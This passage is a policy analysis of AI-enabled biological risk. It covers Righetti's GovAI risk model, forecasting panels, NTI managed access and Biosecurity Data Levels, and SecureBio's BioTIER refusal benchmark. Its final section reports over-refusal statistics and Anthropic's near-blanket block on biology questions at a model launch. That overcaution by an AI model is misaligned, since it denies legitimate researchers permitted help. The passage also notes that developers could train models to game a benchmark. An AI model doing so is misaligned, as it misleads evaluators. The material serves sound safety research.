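The institute's forecasters gave an overall probability, whereas Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, calculated one by multiplying separate estimates of six factors, and rated the evidence for each. The report, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers a single scenario in which an individual, or a group of up to five people, acts without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread between people.

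| Factor | What it estimates | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | How many people have the relevant education and enough money | High |
| Laboratory success | The share who could do the laboratory work under good conditions | Low |
| Operational success | The share who could also succeed in the real world without being stopped | Medium |
| Radicalisation | The share who would try in a given year | Low |
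| Escalation | The chance that a release would grow into an epidemic | Low |
| Damage | The number of deaths if it did | High |

Righetti based his estimates on three kinds of evidence. Historical cases show what past attackers did, but there are few of them, and by one count he cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. He therefore also used reference classes, which are groups of comparable events with better data. For example, records of natural epidemics helped him estimate how many people a deliberate one might kill. He filled many of the remaining gaps with expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' judgements.

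To judge how long an attacker would keep trying, Righetti looked at the planning of past terrorist plots and at forecasters' answers. He also compared the result with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, but only as a sanity check, acknowledging the obvious problem with applying such data to terrorists.

He then supposed that AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates who could re-create a virus by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. With no new safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In a second scenario, AI or another technology also helped to discover new viruses. The probability rose only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reached 52,000 a year because Righetti assumed that the epidemics would be much deadlier. This fits the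 argument for ranking capabilities by consequence, since a capability that makes epidemics only slightly more frequent can still account for most of the expected deaths.

GovAI's probabilities are similar to the institute's, but the two sets of estimates cover different events and are not independent. Righetti counted smaller epidemics and a narrower set of culprits, and he drew on the institute's survey for several of his factors.

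### The premises that matter most

The 90% range for Righetti's first estimate is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI assistance and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the range without AI is above his central estimate with AI, so a reader could accept his method and still think today's risk is higher than the risk he expects with AI.

Intent is one of the main sources of this uncertainty. Righetti assumed that more people would attempt an attack if they knew AI improved their chances, and doubled the rate of attempts among people without a relevant PhD. Multiplying his central values suggests that the 1.0% would be about 0.6% without this assumption. So roughly half of the increase comes from a judgement about motivation, which no test of an AI model can measure. Righetti listed radicalisation among the factors with the weakest evidence, though he noted national security agencies may have private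 data.

The factors also amplify one another. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only graduates' laboratory success rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only the share of graduates who would try rose to one in a million. When both rose together, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. An evaluator who studied each change separately and added the results would miss most of these deaths.

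Eleven reviewers checked the model in March and April 2025. Five were superforecasters. The other six were subject experts, whom Righetti chose for their differing views, including Kathleen Vogel, who had criticised American intelligence assessments for neglecting the social side of biotechnology. In several cases, two reviewers gave ranges for the same factor that did not overlap. Reviewers disagreed more on questions further from the data. The group's typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

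Righetti reported that the reviewers' medians were similar to his own. This is fair for the overall levels of risk, but less so for the increase caused by AI, which matters most for setting a threshold.

| Who estimated | Expected deaths a year before | With AI assistance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| All eleven reviewers (median) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
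| The six experts (median) | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

Subtracting one group median from another is crude, because each median may reflect a different person's estimate. Still, the subject experts seem to have expected a much smaller change than Righetti did. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. He acknowledged this trade-off between informing reviewers and anchoring them.

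Vogel criticizes intelligence assessments, and International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* extends her criticism to nongovernmental ones. The same criticism applies to the structure of Righetti's model, which includes motivation only as a single rate and cannot explain why people turn to biological weapons or give up on them.

### Can anyone forecast something this rare?

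Nobody can check a forecast of a rare epidemic against frequent outcomes, as a weather forecaster can with daily predictions of rain. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years. If it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 47%. Fifty years without an epidemic would favour the lower figure by less than two to one, and AI would have changed greatly by then.

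With so little feedback, reasonable people can hold very different views. The institute later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005%, or one such outbreak in 20,000 years, and a quarter were at or above 1%, or one a century. The survey counted laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases as "human-caused", so even the forecasters who gave high answers were not necessarily predicting terrorism.

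The choice of panel can change the result. In forecasts used by *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters' answers implied that a person had a 0.002% chance each year of dying in a genetically engineered pandemic, while domain experts' answers implied 0.0075%, almost four times as much. Specialists may know about dangers that generalists overlook, but people who are unusually worried about a danger are also more likely to specialise in it. The panel for the institute's first study included people who attended workshops on AI and biosecurity or worked at biosecurity think tanks, so it may overrepresent people who are worried about the risk, although the study's superforecasters reached similar conclusions.

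Forecasts about the laboratory trial of novices offer a rare chance to check the panels' judgments against a result. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked what share of each group would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The comparison covers only 17 virologists and one trial, so it is weak evidence that superforecasters are better in general. The forecasts were also about novices in a laboratory, and someone who predicts their results correctly may still be wrong about terrorists.

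Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, but they underestimated how soon it would do well on a written test. Most participants in the first study thought that AI would not match a top team on the virology test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Assuming that experts always underestimate AI would have corrected the forecasts about the test but made the forecasts about laboratory help worse.

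The 1.5% figure for 2028 is better read as a forecast about the model the first panel imagined than as an estimate of the current risk. Its condition has now been met, but the later survey, which began after o3 had matched the virologists, still had a median of 0.3%. Part of the gap may be due to somewhat different panels and questions, and to the stronger safeguards companies had by then. When asked to imagine a model that could beat top virologists, the first panel also probably pictured one far more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be.

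*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that human experts became less certain and gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the AI capabilities they considered moved beyond anything yet observed. Language models simulating experts did not show this pattern. The study concerned ransomware, but the finding is a reason for caution about using simulated experts to reduce the cost of biological forecasts.

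### Two workshops on what experts dispute

Surveys show how far apart experts are, and discussions can help explain why. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute brought more than 50 experts to a roundtable in Washington. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (FAS, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk, but some emphasised lower barriers to causing harm and others an increase in the maximum possible harm. Some thought AI could shorten the path to harmful results, while others cautioned that nobody could yet say with confidence how quickly this would happen.

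In a background paper for the event, Yong-Bee Lim of FAS wrote that there was no agreement about which risks were most likely or deserved priority. Some specialists regard biological weapons as inevitable, while others see significant barriers to developing them. Lim also argued that intent is "as key as capability", which matches the GovAI model's numerical results.

Participants thought that slow testing made these disputes harder to settle. One noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Despite this, the group largely agreed on combining safeguards on models with DNA screening, monitoring and preparation for outbreaks. People who disagree about whether the risk is 0.01% or 1% can still support measures that are cheap or that also help against natural disease.

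RAND and NTI had held a smaller workshop, with about 25 experts, in Paris that February. RAND's summary, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, says that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how capable leading models are or the worst harm they might enable. The organisers collected questionnaires beforehand, but the summary reports common themes and gives little idea of how views were distributed, so it is less useful as evidence of disagreement. In the full report of the same name, Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) recommend "if-then" thresholds based on measurable indicators "even when full risk quantification is impractical".

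### The case for using numbers anyway

An if-then threshold can be set without publishing a probability, but whoever sets it still has to judge that the danger beyond it justifies the burden of responding. Omitting the number makes that judgement harder for others to see and challenge.

Forecasters who give numbers can also state how much new evidence changes their estimates. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%. So they thought that making novices five times as successful would roughly double the overall risk. A company could dispute that ratio more easily than a statement that the trial was "somewhat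 reassuring". The forecasters' answers were also closer together the second time, but they had seen one another's forecasts, so some may have been following the group.

Righetti argues that his estimates justify action but not overreaction, and that governments should weigh the risk against other public health priorities. He valued 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion. Suppose a set of safeguards would cost society $10 billion a year, including the value of the research it would hinder. By Righetti's estimate, the safeguards would be worthwhile if they removed at least a tenth of the added risk. If the added toll were only 2,000 deaths a year, as the six experts' medians suggest, they would have to remove at least 60%. A regulator who expected them to remove nine-tenths, as the institute's panel did for its own package, could go ahead without settling which estimate was right.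 If they were likely to remove only a third, the decision would depend on whether Righetti or his reviewers were right.

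## Which tools and data should be restricted, and for whom?

Two proposals from early 2026 for specialised biology differ in what they would restrict. NTI proposes controlling who can use biological AI tools, with stricter conditions for riskier ones. A group of researchers in law, medicine and AI proposes controlling who can obtain the most sensitive data for training such tools. Both proposals would leave most tools and data open.

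### NTI's managed-access framework

Managed access means giving a tool only to users who meet stated criteria. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) set out NTI's version after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. They sort tools into four risk levels by how much a tool's abilities could help someone do harm. Few developers know enough about weapons programmes and likely attackers to make a full assessment, so Carter and Butchello offer a shorter method. The developer compares the tool with a list of possible misuses adapted from the Global Risk Index, then considers three factors that may raise the tool's risk level.

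A tool may belong at a higher level of concern if it learned from new experimental data that its developers produced themselves, because it may have abilities that nobody could get from public data. The same may be true if it works across many kinds of organism, or if it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed that the designs work.

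The conditions for access depend on how much of the tool a user receives. A developer can release the full model, meaning its code, training data and trained parameters. Someone who has all of these can modify the tool and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back. The developer can instead run the tool as a hosted service, where users send requests over the internet. The developer then keeps control of the model and can look for unusual patterns of use and refuse requests.

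| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

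From level 2 upwards, users of a hosted service have to meet only the conditions that apply to the full model one level down.

Carter and Butchello's example of a low-risk tool is a large model trained on protein or genetic sequences from many forms of life, whose abilities nobody has confirmed by experiment. It belongs at level 2, so anyone, including a retired biologist with no affiliation, could use it through a hosted service. To download the full model, a user would need a valid email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. The licence would let them share it only with people who also qualify.

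The medium-risk example is a model that designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy, so that the treatment can work in people already immune to the virus. The model probably would not work for other viruses. At level 3, a gene-therapy researcher could use the hosted service after the same kind of registration that was required to download the first model. To get the full model, the researcher would also have to confirm their identity (for instance in a video call), show some connection to the scientific community (such as publications), and explain why they need it. The licence would forbid passing the model on.

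The narrow gene-therapy tool ranks above the general model, even though generality is one of the factors that can raise a tool's level. Carter and Butchello give no rule for weighing the factors, so two developers might put the same tool at different levels. If a developer wrongly placed a level 3 tool at level 2, anyone could use the hosted version without any check. Carter and Butchello describe their method as a starting point and want funders to pay for public scoring guides that biosecurity experts have reviewed.

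### Who checks the users?

At level 4, the host would also verify the user's project by asking for funding documents or contacting a colleague who knows about the work. Companies that make DNA to order often check more than this when a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are reasonable for AI tools because they supply only information.

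Even light checks take time. As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 people a year asked for a level 3 tool and each check took 20 minutes, one person would need about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, to do them all. Many of these tools come from university groups that have nobody to do this work.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) would have research institutions do much of the vetting, following the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. A scientist would apply through their employer, which would confirm the scientist's identity and vouch for the proposed use. The host would keep a list of trusted institutions. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules could lose access for all its staff, and hosts could share lists of those they had excluded.

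The host would also screen the tool's outputs and monitor how each person's use changed. A vaccine developer whose designs resembled viral proteins might trigger a review, but their declared purpose would explain the resemblance and they could continue working. The host would look more closely at similar designs from someone who had declared an unrelated purpose.

Monitoring of this kind will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a host has 10,000 users, two of whom intend harm, and its monitoring catches both but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reviewers would receive about 102 cases, two of which would involve someone who intends harm. This is a good reason for Feldman and colleagues' rule that a person, not a program, should decide whether to suspend someone. A host also needs enough staff to review the cases.

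Feldman and colleagues expect their system to work best against people acting alone. They acknowledge that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, that careful misuse by a genuine employee would be hard to detect, and that none of these checks apply to a tool people can run on their own computers.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting data before a tool exists. Several of them had earlier proposed testing AI tools for capabilities instead of relying on lists of pathogens, and the group uses those capabilities to decide which data are of concern.

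Like the National Academies, which proposed watching for new datasets, Bloomfield and colleagues reason that a model's capabilities depend on its training data. Computing power and programming skill are becoming easier to obtain, but producing good biological data still takes money and expertise. They therefore think controls on data may be among the most effective available.

Their scheme has five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name is modeled on the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated. The table describes each tier by the kind of knowledge it is meant to protect.

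| Tier | What an AI model might learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex life | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits relevant to pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits that make viruses dangerous to people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | How a potential pandemic virus might become more dangerous than its natural form | Screening in advance |

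Nearly all biological data would fall into BDL-0. All the restricted tiers concern viruses, which fits the view that evaluators should prioritize pandemics. Data relevant only to smaller harms would stay unrestricted.

The technical controls also accumulate from tier to tier. At BDL-1, the data provider would log who used the data and limit how much each person could take. For the top two tiers, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their programs there and take away only results that had passed a check. English health researchers already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. An AI model trained on the most hazardous data could not leave the system in its raw form, so restricting the data at these tiers would also restrict the resulting tool.

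Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the scheme only to newly created data. This avoids a futile attempt to withdraw existing files, since, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) pointed out, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. But it also means that the scheme would do little at first and become more useful as scientists produced better data.

In the United States, Congress would have to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The rules would cover privately funded scientists too, unlike most American rules on risky research.

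The authors want rules that leave little room for subjective judgement. They criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in American research policy, yet they define every restricted tier as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They accept that the board would have to turn these definitions into objective rules. Until it did, two committees could easily disagree about the same dataset.

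### Does leaving data out of training work?

The best evidence that training data shape a model's capabilities comes from Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3, whose developers excluded certain data on viruses. Both models then did worse on tasks related to those viruses. Rivera (2025) noted in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), that the exclusions in ESM3 and an earlier version of Evo did not significantly affect the models' general performance. So developers can weaken one ability without making the tool much worse for other uses, although vaccine researchers may need the weakened ability.

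In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, which assesses this safeguard in protein models that anyone can download. The paper describes the safeguard as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once other people can modify the model. Rivera had similarly concluded that leaving data out works only when combined with controls on access to the finished model.

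These results give Bloomfield and colleagues' reasoning only limited support, because they come from a small number of models and mostly from tests on a computer. If a model does badly without certain data today, that also does not prove that a better model would do badly without it. Bloomfield and colleagues call their scheme "a vocabulary and set of hypotheses" and ask for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect. They are least sure of their assumption that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. Some existing models make useful predictions from more basic data than the scheme assumes they need. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the tiers if large models can generalise well enough from such data.

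### When each control fails

Developers can restrict access to a tool even if they trained it entirely on public data. But this achieves very little if even one other developer releases an equally capable tool for download. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) also warns that managed access may lose its value if AI agents can re-create a withheld tool from limited public information.

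A control on data does not need developers' cooperation, because it also affects those who would refuse to manage access. It fails if the necessary data are already public, if a model can learn the ability from unrestricted data, or if someone in another country publishes an equivalent dataset. Outsiders also cannot easily judge what a model might gain from proprietary or state-controlled data, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) points out. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the scheme can work in the long run only if all countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

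The two controls partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If Bloomfield and colleagues are right, a laboratory could release more tools openly, because people who downloaded them would lack the data needed to make them dangerous. Where the data are already public, only the control on access to the tool remains. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, describes the two proposals as layers of a single defence. But neither layer helps much when both the relevant data and a capable tool are already public.

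Both sets of rules could apply to the same scientists. Suppose a university laboratory plans experiments to produce data for training a vaccine-design tool. It would have to classify the data before starting, and might have to store them in a secure environment. The new data could also raise the finished tool's risk level, so the laboratory might have to check everyone who wanted to use it. Each requirement may be reasonable by itself, but neither proposal estimates their combined burden.

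### The cost to researchers

In September 2025 Rivera argued that managed access was not yet justified for biological tools. He said that experts had no shared account of how anyone would misuse the tools, so developers could not know which ones to restrict or whom to keep out, and that controls would probably impede legitimate science more than they improved security. However, he expected riskier tools in the near to medium term and recommended preparing public facilities to host them. Carter and Butchello have since supplied some of the missing guidance, though not the detailed account of threats that he wanted. Their tiers also partly answer his objection, because a developer would restrict only the tools that raised concern. RAND's Steph Guerra told Owens (2026), in an interview for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds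 in biology but was advancing very fast. Guerra supported tiered access, so that legitimate scientists could still obtain the data most open to misuse.

Restrictions also make it harder for scientists to check one another's work. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code, a group of researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code. The hosted version allowed only ten requests a day, which made independent testing difficult. The researchers also warned that other teams would waste effort rebuilding the tool, as had already happened with AlphaFold 2. Carter and Butchello reply that hosts should treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, to the full model if necessary. That would mostly answer the objection for reviewers the host approves, but it would not restore everyone's freedom to check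 a published result.

Hosted services are less useful to scientists who want to improve a tool or connect it to other tools. Carter and Butchello point out that some services let users adapt a model with their own data without receiving its trained parameters. This helps with common adaptations, but the host still decides which changes are possible.

Academic careers reward openness too. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author serves on promotion committees, reports that these committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. It expects that most would not give researchers similar credit for releasing a tool under managed access. Many journals and funders also require authors to share their data and tools. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals create or support managed-access platforms, which might let authors share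 a tool and still control who uses it.

The proposals could help or hurt poorer institutions. A free download is of little use to a laboratory without powerful computers or staff who can run the software, so a well-designed hosted service could reach more people than an open release. But the usual evidence that a user is legitimate favours people at established, well-funded institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, a person instead of a program to assess unusual cases, and free or cheap access for every legitimate user.

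Relying on institutions to vouch for people may make this problem worse. Feldman and colleagues suggest letting institutions sponsor outsiders and treating a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. But an institution would risk its own standing by sponsoring an outsider, so it might prefer to refuse people it doesn't know. A scientist from a new laboratory in a poor country could then look dangerous only because nobody at a trusted institution knew them.

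Rivera considered cost the greatest practical barrier. Most academic groups cannot afford servers for outside users, and they rarely get money to maintain a service after a project ends. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a secure research environment. User fees might cover its running costs, but they would burden small laboratories most. US national laboratories already have the staff and equipment to host such tools. However, some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the American government. They also warned that some researchers might hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

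None of these measures can withdraw tools that developers have already released, including most of those that the Global Risk Index rated red. Supporters can reply that it still makes sense to restrict the next generation, because the most capable tools of two years ago are rarely the most capable now. This argument is strongest if new tools far exceed old ones in the abilities of concern. If they are only slightly better, a restriction would mostly burden researchers and prevent little harm.

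### Free expression and outbreaks

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that governments should be wary of restricting data because free expression is important. Their proposal raises this problem more sharply than existing research policy does, because a scientist who dislikes the conditions of a government grant can look for other funding but could not opt out of a law that covered all scientists.

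They answer with a narrow scope, clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to an independent body. These protections respond to complaints about how American officials control access to human genetic data. Scientists can wait months for a decision, and some say that refusals have seemed arbitrary or aimed at lines of research that officials disliked. An appeal would help someone whom a committee had treated unfairly, but it would not satisfy people who think that governments should never decide who may read scientific data.

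Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a scenario in which the scheme was in force in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and companies were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research from those weeks might have fallen into the restricted tiers.

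Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this, and would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The commentary supports the scheme overall but questions whether the exception would work quickly enough. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, so an expert panel would have had to decide before it had the evidence it needed. An exception that began automatically when health authorities reported an unfamiliar disease, and that a panel could later end, would avoid the delay. It would also release some sensitive data during outbreaks that turned out to be minor. But a few weeks can matter a great deal to early vaccine work, so releasing data unnecessarily seems better than releasing it late, at least for the lower tiers.

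The same problem can arise with tools, as it did when vaccine researchers working on mpox waited weeks to use AlphaFold 3. Carter and Butchello stress that tools for responding to pandemics must be accessible to legitimate users, but do not propose a specific exception for outbreaks.

### Adoption by late 2026

Several organisations were managing access before NTI published its framework. Anyone can use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, while users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download its trained parameters. The company behind ESM3 offers the model as a hosted service and releases a smaller version for academic research. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. These examples show that managed access is practical, but they are weaker evidence of agreement about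 biosecurity, because companies often have commercial reasons for such limits.

Other examples have an explicit security purpose. In October 2025, Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science announced tiered access to sensitive material from Microsoft's study of DNA screening. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, has committed to a platform that would give responsible users broad and fair access to its biological AI tools.

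Developers of general-purpose models have also begun to give some users more access than others. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would extend access to its GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health. In August, Owens reported that Anthropic was withholding protein design and other research biology capabilities from general users of its most capable model. Approved users may therefore be able to do things that the public cannot, so it is important to assess the versions they receive. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies' risk evaluations covered such programmes less consistently than ordinary releases, and recommended that companies evaluate both.

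Controls on data are still mainly proposals. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, another EBRC paper, proposed managed access for American biological data more broadly, partly because the data are scattered and hard to combine. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026) also presents secure, tiered sharing as a way to help both research and security. Scientists may find this argument easier to accept, because they would get better data in return for accepting some checks. The rules in force have changed less. Most still apply to lists of named agents, pathogens and genetic sequences, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, an editorial from August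 2026.

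## Which biological questions should a general-purpose model refuse?

An AI company can let its model answer a biology question for everyone, only for users it has vetted, or for nobody. In July 2026 SecureBio published *BioTIER*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built around a policy that uses all three options. SecureBio's specialists sorted 542 questions into three sets by how much harm an answer might help someone cause.

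| Set | What it is for | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | The very small share of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | No general user |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research knowledge with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists, with oversight from their institutions |
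| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions that touch on risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio also recommends that developers remove the material in the first set from their training data, with an exception only for researchers who check whether the removal worked. This is stricter than NTI's plan for biological AI tools, which lets a scientist with a suitable project use even a high-risk tool. The strictness is easier to accept because SecureBio thinks the first set should contain only a tiny fraction of the knowledge in tens of millions of biomedical articles, although 46% of the test questions are about material in that set.

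### Why one score is not enough

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions by hand, varying the tone, length and directness so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. Each question went through three rounds of expert review, and SecureBio kept it only if the reviewers reached a consensus. This review makes the classification more credible but probably removed some of the most disputed questions, so the boundary may be harder to apply in practice than in the benchmark.

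SecureBio put each question to each model ten times. It counted a refusal if the company's filters blocked the exchange or if the reply left out the substance of what the user asked for. A reply that gave only general information therefore counted as a refusal, but a full answer with a warning did not. Three other AI models judged the replies by majority vote, and all three agreed about 96% of the time.

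Each model receives two scores: the share of the 398 questions in the two restricted sets that it refuses, and the share of the 144 harmless questions that it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and would be no use to a biology student. A single score across all 542 questions would hide this problem, because 398 of them call for a refusal and the same model would score 73%.

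Two models can get the same first score but differ in an important way. A model that refused all 249 questions in the highest-risk set and answered all 149 in the dual-use set would score 63%. A model that refused every dual-use question but only 100 of the highest-risk ones would get the same score and be much more worrying. The first model's behavior is what SecureBio recommends for a model whose users are all verified scientists.

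### How 52 models scored

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. The share of restricted questions the models refused ranged from under 6% to over 96%. They differed much less on the harmless questions, where most models answered more than 98% and the lowest-scoring model answered 76%.

The model that refused the largest share of restricted questions also answered the smallest share of harmless ones. Eight models refused more than 90% of the restricted questions and answered 76% to 89% of the harmless ones. The next strictest group refused roughly 65% to 80% of the restricted questions but answered at least 95% of the harmless ones. Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) was therefore mainly a problem among the strictest models, and under-refusal (answering requests that a model should decline) was far more common.

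SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. The best evidence comes from a model that SecureBio tested twice, some weeks apart. After the developer added filters outside the model, its refusals of restricted questions rose by 28 percentage points, to about 74%, and its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. No model in the study scored above 90% on both refusing restricted questions and answering harmless ones, so it remains unclear whether the strictest models could avoid a trade-off between the two.

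SecureBio retested three other models at the same time. The refusal rate on restricted questions fell by 12 and 15 percentage points for two of them and stayed the same for the third. A company that runs its own model can change the safeguards without changing the model's name, so a score applies only to the date of the test. A regulator who relied on a pre-release result would need to repeat the test regularly.

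The harmless questions also tended to be shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, so a model could separate the sets partly by how detailed and practical a question was, without recognising the biological risk. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, reduces this problem with groups of three questions that share the same framing and differ only in biological risk. It also includes 15 questions that every model should refuse, and three models failed this check. The check is useful because a low refusal rate can mean either that a model is good at recognising legitimate research or that it answers almost anything.

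### What a refusal score leaves out

BioTIER records whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or useful. This matters because bad advice seems to have been one reason novices with AI did not clearly do better in the 2025 laboratory trial. A very capable model that answers only a few restricted questions may provide more uplift than a weak model that answers all of them. SecureBio therefore describes the score as an upper bound on access to information. To judge the risk, a reviewer would also need evidence about the model's capabilities.

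The score can also make a model look safer than it is. SecureBio asked one question at a time, only in English, and did not test jailbreaks or longer conversations. Developers can get access to the benchmark, so they might train a model to refuse its questions but still answer similar ones. SecureBio withheld some questions to help detect this.

Most outsiders cannot check the questions, because SecureBio shares them only with AI developers and verified researchers. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes SecureBio's independence more important. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as one of the company's evaluators. SecureBio reports that its funders had no role in choosing the categories, writing the questions or analysing the results. It would still be valuable for a group without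 such ties to repeat the study.

### Hard cases and the cost to scientists

The strictest models rarely refused questions about ordinary biology. Most of their mistakes were on harmless questions about risky subjects, a category that covers 10 of the 24 themes in the open set. A student might ask why some vaccines contain a weakened live virus, or a journalist what the treaty against biological weapons prohibits. Everyday users probably ask such questions much less often than the benchmark does, so a score of 76% does not mean that a model would turn away a quarter of the people who ask it about biology.

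Clearer definitions would prevent some of these mistakes, but some questions do not contain enough information to classify them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and that safety systems usually lack this information. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A company that blocks all such requests stops legitimate researchers along with people posing as them.

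According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which drew a swift backlash from AI researchers. The blocked questions went to an older, less capable model. Anthropic defended the block by saying that building more precise safeguards first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

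In August Anthropic retrained the classifiers with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its tests the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. That figure covers both justified and mistaken diversions, so it does not show how often the new classifiers are wrong. As a safety margin, the company still blocks some questions that it considers very likely harmless. It acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

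BioTIER has only two outcomes, refusal and answer, so it does not capture well the compromise of sending a question to a weaker model. A student who wants to understand an infection may be served just as well by the weaker model, but a drug developer who needs the best available model may find its answer useless.

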